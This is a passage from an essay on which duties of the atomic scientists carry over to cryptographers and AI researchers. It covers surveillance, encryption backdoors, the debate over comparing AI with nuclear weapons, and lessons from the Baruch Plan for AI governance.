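Fallout is a better precedent for digital surveillance than the bombing of Hiroshima. It spread slowly and invisibly, and worried parents had learned of the danger from scientists such as Linus Pauling. But radioactivity in milk was easier to measure than the number of people who have stayed away from a protest because the police might be tracking their phones.

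Finally, cryptographers can't assume that everyone fears the same thing. Even the scientists who refused to sign the Manifesto agreed with Russell that an H-bomb war would be terrible. By contrast, FBI director James Comey warned in 2014 that encryption would leave the police "going dark", with warrants they could not carry out, and that terrorists, murderers, child pornographers, drug traffickers and money launderers would benefit. Rogaway contrasts this with a view common among surveillance scholars, who see surveillance as a means of control and think privacy improves people's safety as often as it hinders it.

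No proof can show how many uncaught traffickers a country should accept to protect its dissidents, so cryptographers who argue about that should make clear that they are speaking as citizens.

### Encryption protects people as well as hiding them

Frisch and Peierls knew of no good defence against an atomic bomb except a threat to retaliate. Cryptographers can build a defence, which partly reverses the bomb's lesson about refusing to work. A physicist who refused to work on nuclear weapons did not usually make the public less safe, unless a dangerous rival was close to having them. If cryptographers refused to work on encryption, everyone's messages would be open to thieves and governments. Rogaway notes that surveillance of telephones and the internet already helps governments around the world imprison dissidents.

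The same mathematics protects dissidents and drug traffickers, so its inventor can't withhold it from criminals without withholding it from everyone else. A government can try to get around this with key escrow, in which an official body keeps copies of the keys. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted telephone calls and used key escrow, but it failed completely. Rogaway points out that people can refuse to use a system with a backdoor, though he admits this may be hard for those without technical skill.

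Secrecy can do harm in cryptography too. An academic who publishes a way to break a code lets the people who use it switch to something better, even though the work seems like an attack on them. In 2001 researchers published the first of several serious attacks on WEP, the original protection for wireless networks, and a better method replaced it. If they had kept quiet, users would have gone on trusting a broken system. A researcher who finds a flaw may still need to delay publishing while people repair their systems, but never publishing mostly helps whoever finds the flaw next.

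The cypherpunks, a movement of programmers that began in the late 1980s, concluded that they had a duty to write software, which they hoped would protect individuals from powerful institutions. Many of them wanted privacy for individuals and openness from governments and large companies. Rogaway lists Bitcoin, the email encryption program PGP, Tor and WikiLeaks as creations in their style. He once thought the cypherpunks promised far too much, but came to respect them because they understood the practical weaknesses of computer systems better than he did.

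Their record shows why cryptographers can't avoid responsibility by staying out of the subject. If cryptographers neglect private messaging, they help the people who want to read the messages. A physicist who gave up nuclear research for medicine, as Rotblat did, had no similar reason to worry. But the cryptographers' record doesn't show that every such tool is good, since criminals use Bitcoin to demand ransoms, for example.

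### The dispute over comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Writers now apply the atomic precedent to AI more often than to any other kind of computing. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds that this analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

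The most persuasive recent case for the comparison is about the builders rather than the technology. Many people at leading AI companies think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might destroy civilisation. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why they keep working on it and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Some physicists thought the discovery was inevitable, or that an enemy would make the weapon if they didn't. Governments wanted the bomb as a mark of national power. Some people understood the danger in theory but could not believe it would happen.

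Tallarita gives the example of James Chadwick, who realised in the spring of 1941 that somebody would inevitably build a nuclear bomb. Chadwick couldn't sleep and started taking sleeping pills, and in 1969 he said he had taken them every night since. He still led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project. Tallarita admits that he has similarly worried about AI for years without changing how he lives.

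This argument doesn't depend on whether AI needs anything like uranium, so the usual technical objections don't apply. But Tallarita overstates the similarity when he says that the bomb's makers knew it could wipe out humanity. In the early 1940s most of them expected it to destroy cities, and even the Manifesto warned of extinction only because of the H-bomb. AI researchers who believe there is a serious risk of extinction have accepted a greater danger than most Manhattan Project scientists thought they were creating.

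Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author make the fullest recent case against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons for opposing proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

- AI has uses throughout the economy. Fission matters to world politics mainly because of weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy.
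- AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them using one Dutch company's machines. But smugglers have taken large numbers to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse chips.
- A country's position in the world changes as soon as it has one crude nuclear weapon, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees.

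Horowitz and his co-author would rather give more work to existing bodies, such as those that set rules for aviation and telecommunications. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call that prospect ambiguous and unproven.

These are good reasons not to copy nuclear institutions, but they hardly affect whether scientists should warn the public or refuse a job. The point about gradual value may even make AI more worrying. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from additional warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, see no obvious level at which better AI would stop being worth having, so competitors may never feel they have enough.

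Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison in another way. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many draw them from the differences. Researchers who compare chips with uranium notice that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model for anyone to copy. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history. But if the comparison counts as a success whether or not the two technologies match, nothing could show that it is a bad one, and a politician who wants a second Manhattan Project will probably overlook the differences.

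### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons from the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts to put atomic energy under international control, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, and drew nine lessons for later technologies such as AI. Some of the lessons are encouraging. Proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy. People who think mainly about national power may support them, and may be essential to their success. Technical experts can do a great deal to shape a plan, although opponents will call them politically naive.

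The other lessons are more discouraging. Supporters of the same plan will want it for different reasons. Public pressure and arguments about secrecy will affect the outcome. Governments improvise with poor information and short-term aims. A workable agreement is hard to reach, and a country that tries to cooperate risks losing some of its advantages.

Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about how much of this applies to AI. They point out that private companies lead its development, that accidents may be harder to prevent because AI systems adapt, and that other countries will find an agreement harder to verify. By 1946 diplomats had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, but AI may not cause a comparable disaster before governments have to decide. In 2021 they described AI research as much more open than nuclear research had been, but that difference has narrowed because leading companies now reveal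 little about how they train their best models.

They also warn that one historical episode can't prove much, and think the negotiations would probably have failed anyway because there were so many obstacles. Their study is therefore more useful for preparing than for forecasting. In early 1946 Oppenheimer and four colleagues had about two months to produce a plan. AI researchers who expect governments to ask for a plan at short notice could start drafting now, and could show drafts to people who care more about national security than about AI safety.

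### One precedent, several dangers

People who cite the atomic scientists disagree about what computer scientists should fear. In 2015 Rogaway discounted the danger of machine superintelligence and worried about surveillance. The engineer Emily Gorcenski, in *Oppenheimer and AI* (2023), also rejects the idea that superintelligent machines will kill everyone. She fears lost jobs, a dying culture, and an opaque technology controlled by a few rich companies. Coxon, by contrast, resigned over the danger from superintelligence that Rogaway and Gorcenski dismissed.

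Some critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself has imposed this story. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that it draws attention away from data centres and AI in warfare while executives get rich. The critics are right that companies have an interest in sounding powerful, but a claim can suit a company and still be true. A future danger also does not make present harms less real.

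*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on international security, suggests that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the long cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The essay warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

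Physicists in 1955 could point to the measured effects of actual explosions. A computer scientist who mentions Oppenheimer has shown only that scientists sometimes build terrible things. To show that surveillance, unemployment or superintelligence is also terrible, they would need evidence about each of them that isn't found in the history of the bomb.

### Which duties transfer, and to whom

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 4 December 2026) treats the Manhattan Project as a cautionary tale for AI developers. It draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and agency, and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. The claim about influence fits senior AI researchers, whom companies compete to hire, better than it fits the atomic scientists, who failed to prevent either the bombing of Japan or the H-bomb. Influence is also a risky basis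 for the duty, because anyone who feels powerless can then claim to have no duty. Szilard's argument from secrecy is a better basis because it depends on scientists' knowledge rather than their power.

The duty to warn therefore transfers best. It falls on researchers inside AI companies, engineers who run surveillance systems, and cryptographers who can tell whether a proposed backdoor is safe. They should also disclose who pays them. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, about Cold War experts who campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private. AI researchers who own shares in companies they call dangerous have a similar conflict of interest.

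The duty to refuse also applies to people in computing who work on a particular harmful product, such as software for spying on journalists, especially if they have rare skills or can act together. It doesn't give everyone in computing a reason to resign. The duty Rogaway describes, to choose more useful research, falls mainly on academics with secure jobs. It is particularly strong in cryptography, where they can build the protection that people lack.

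Engineers can also prepare for agreements that politicians don't yet want. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends starting the technical work on verifying limits on AI now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. Nuclear history supports this, since scientists from both sides of the Cold War were discussing how to detect secret tests five years before their governments signed a test ban.

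Some of the responsibility belongs to company executives rather than scientists. Gibbons compares the heads of leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Any harm from releasing a model is less direct than the harm from a nuclear strike, because it comes later, when other people misuse the model. But a chief executive who decides to release a dangerous model can't say, as the scientists at Los Alamos could, that an elected government will decide what to do with it.

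Scientists who want such decisions in public hands could begin with their own governments. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than designing international frameworks. The atomic scientists' record somewhat supports starting at home, since they helped defeat the May-Johnson bill in Congress but could not get the Soviet Union to accept international control.
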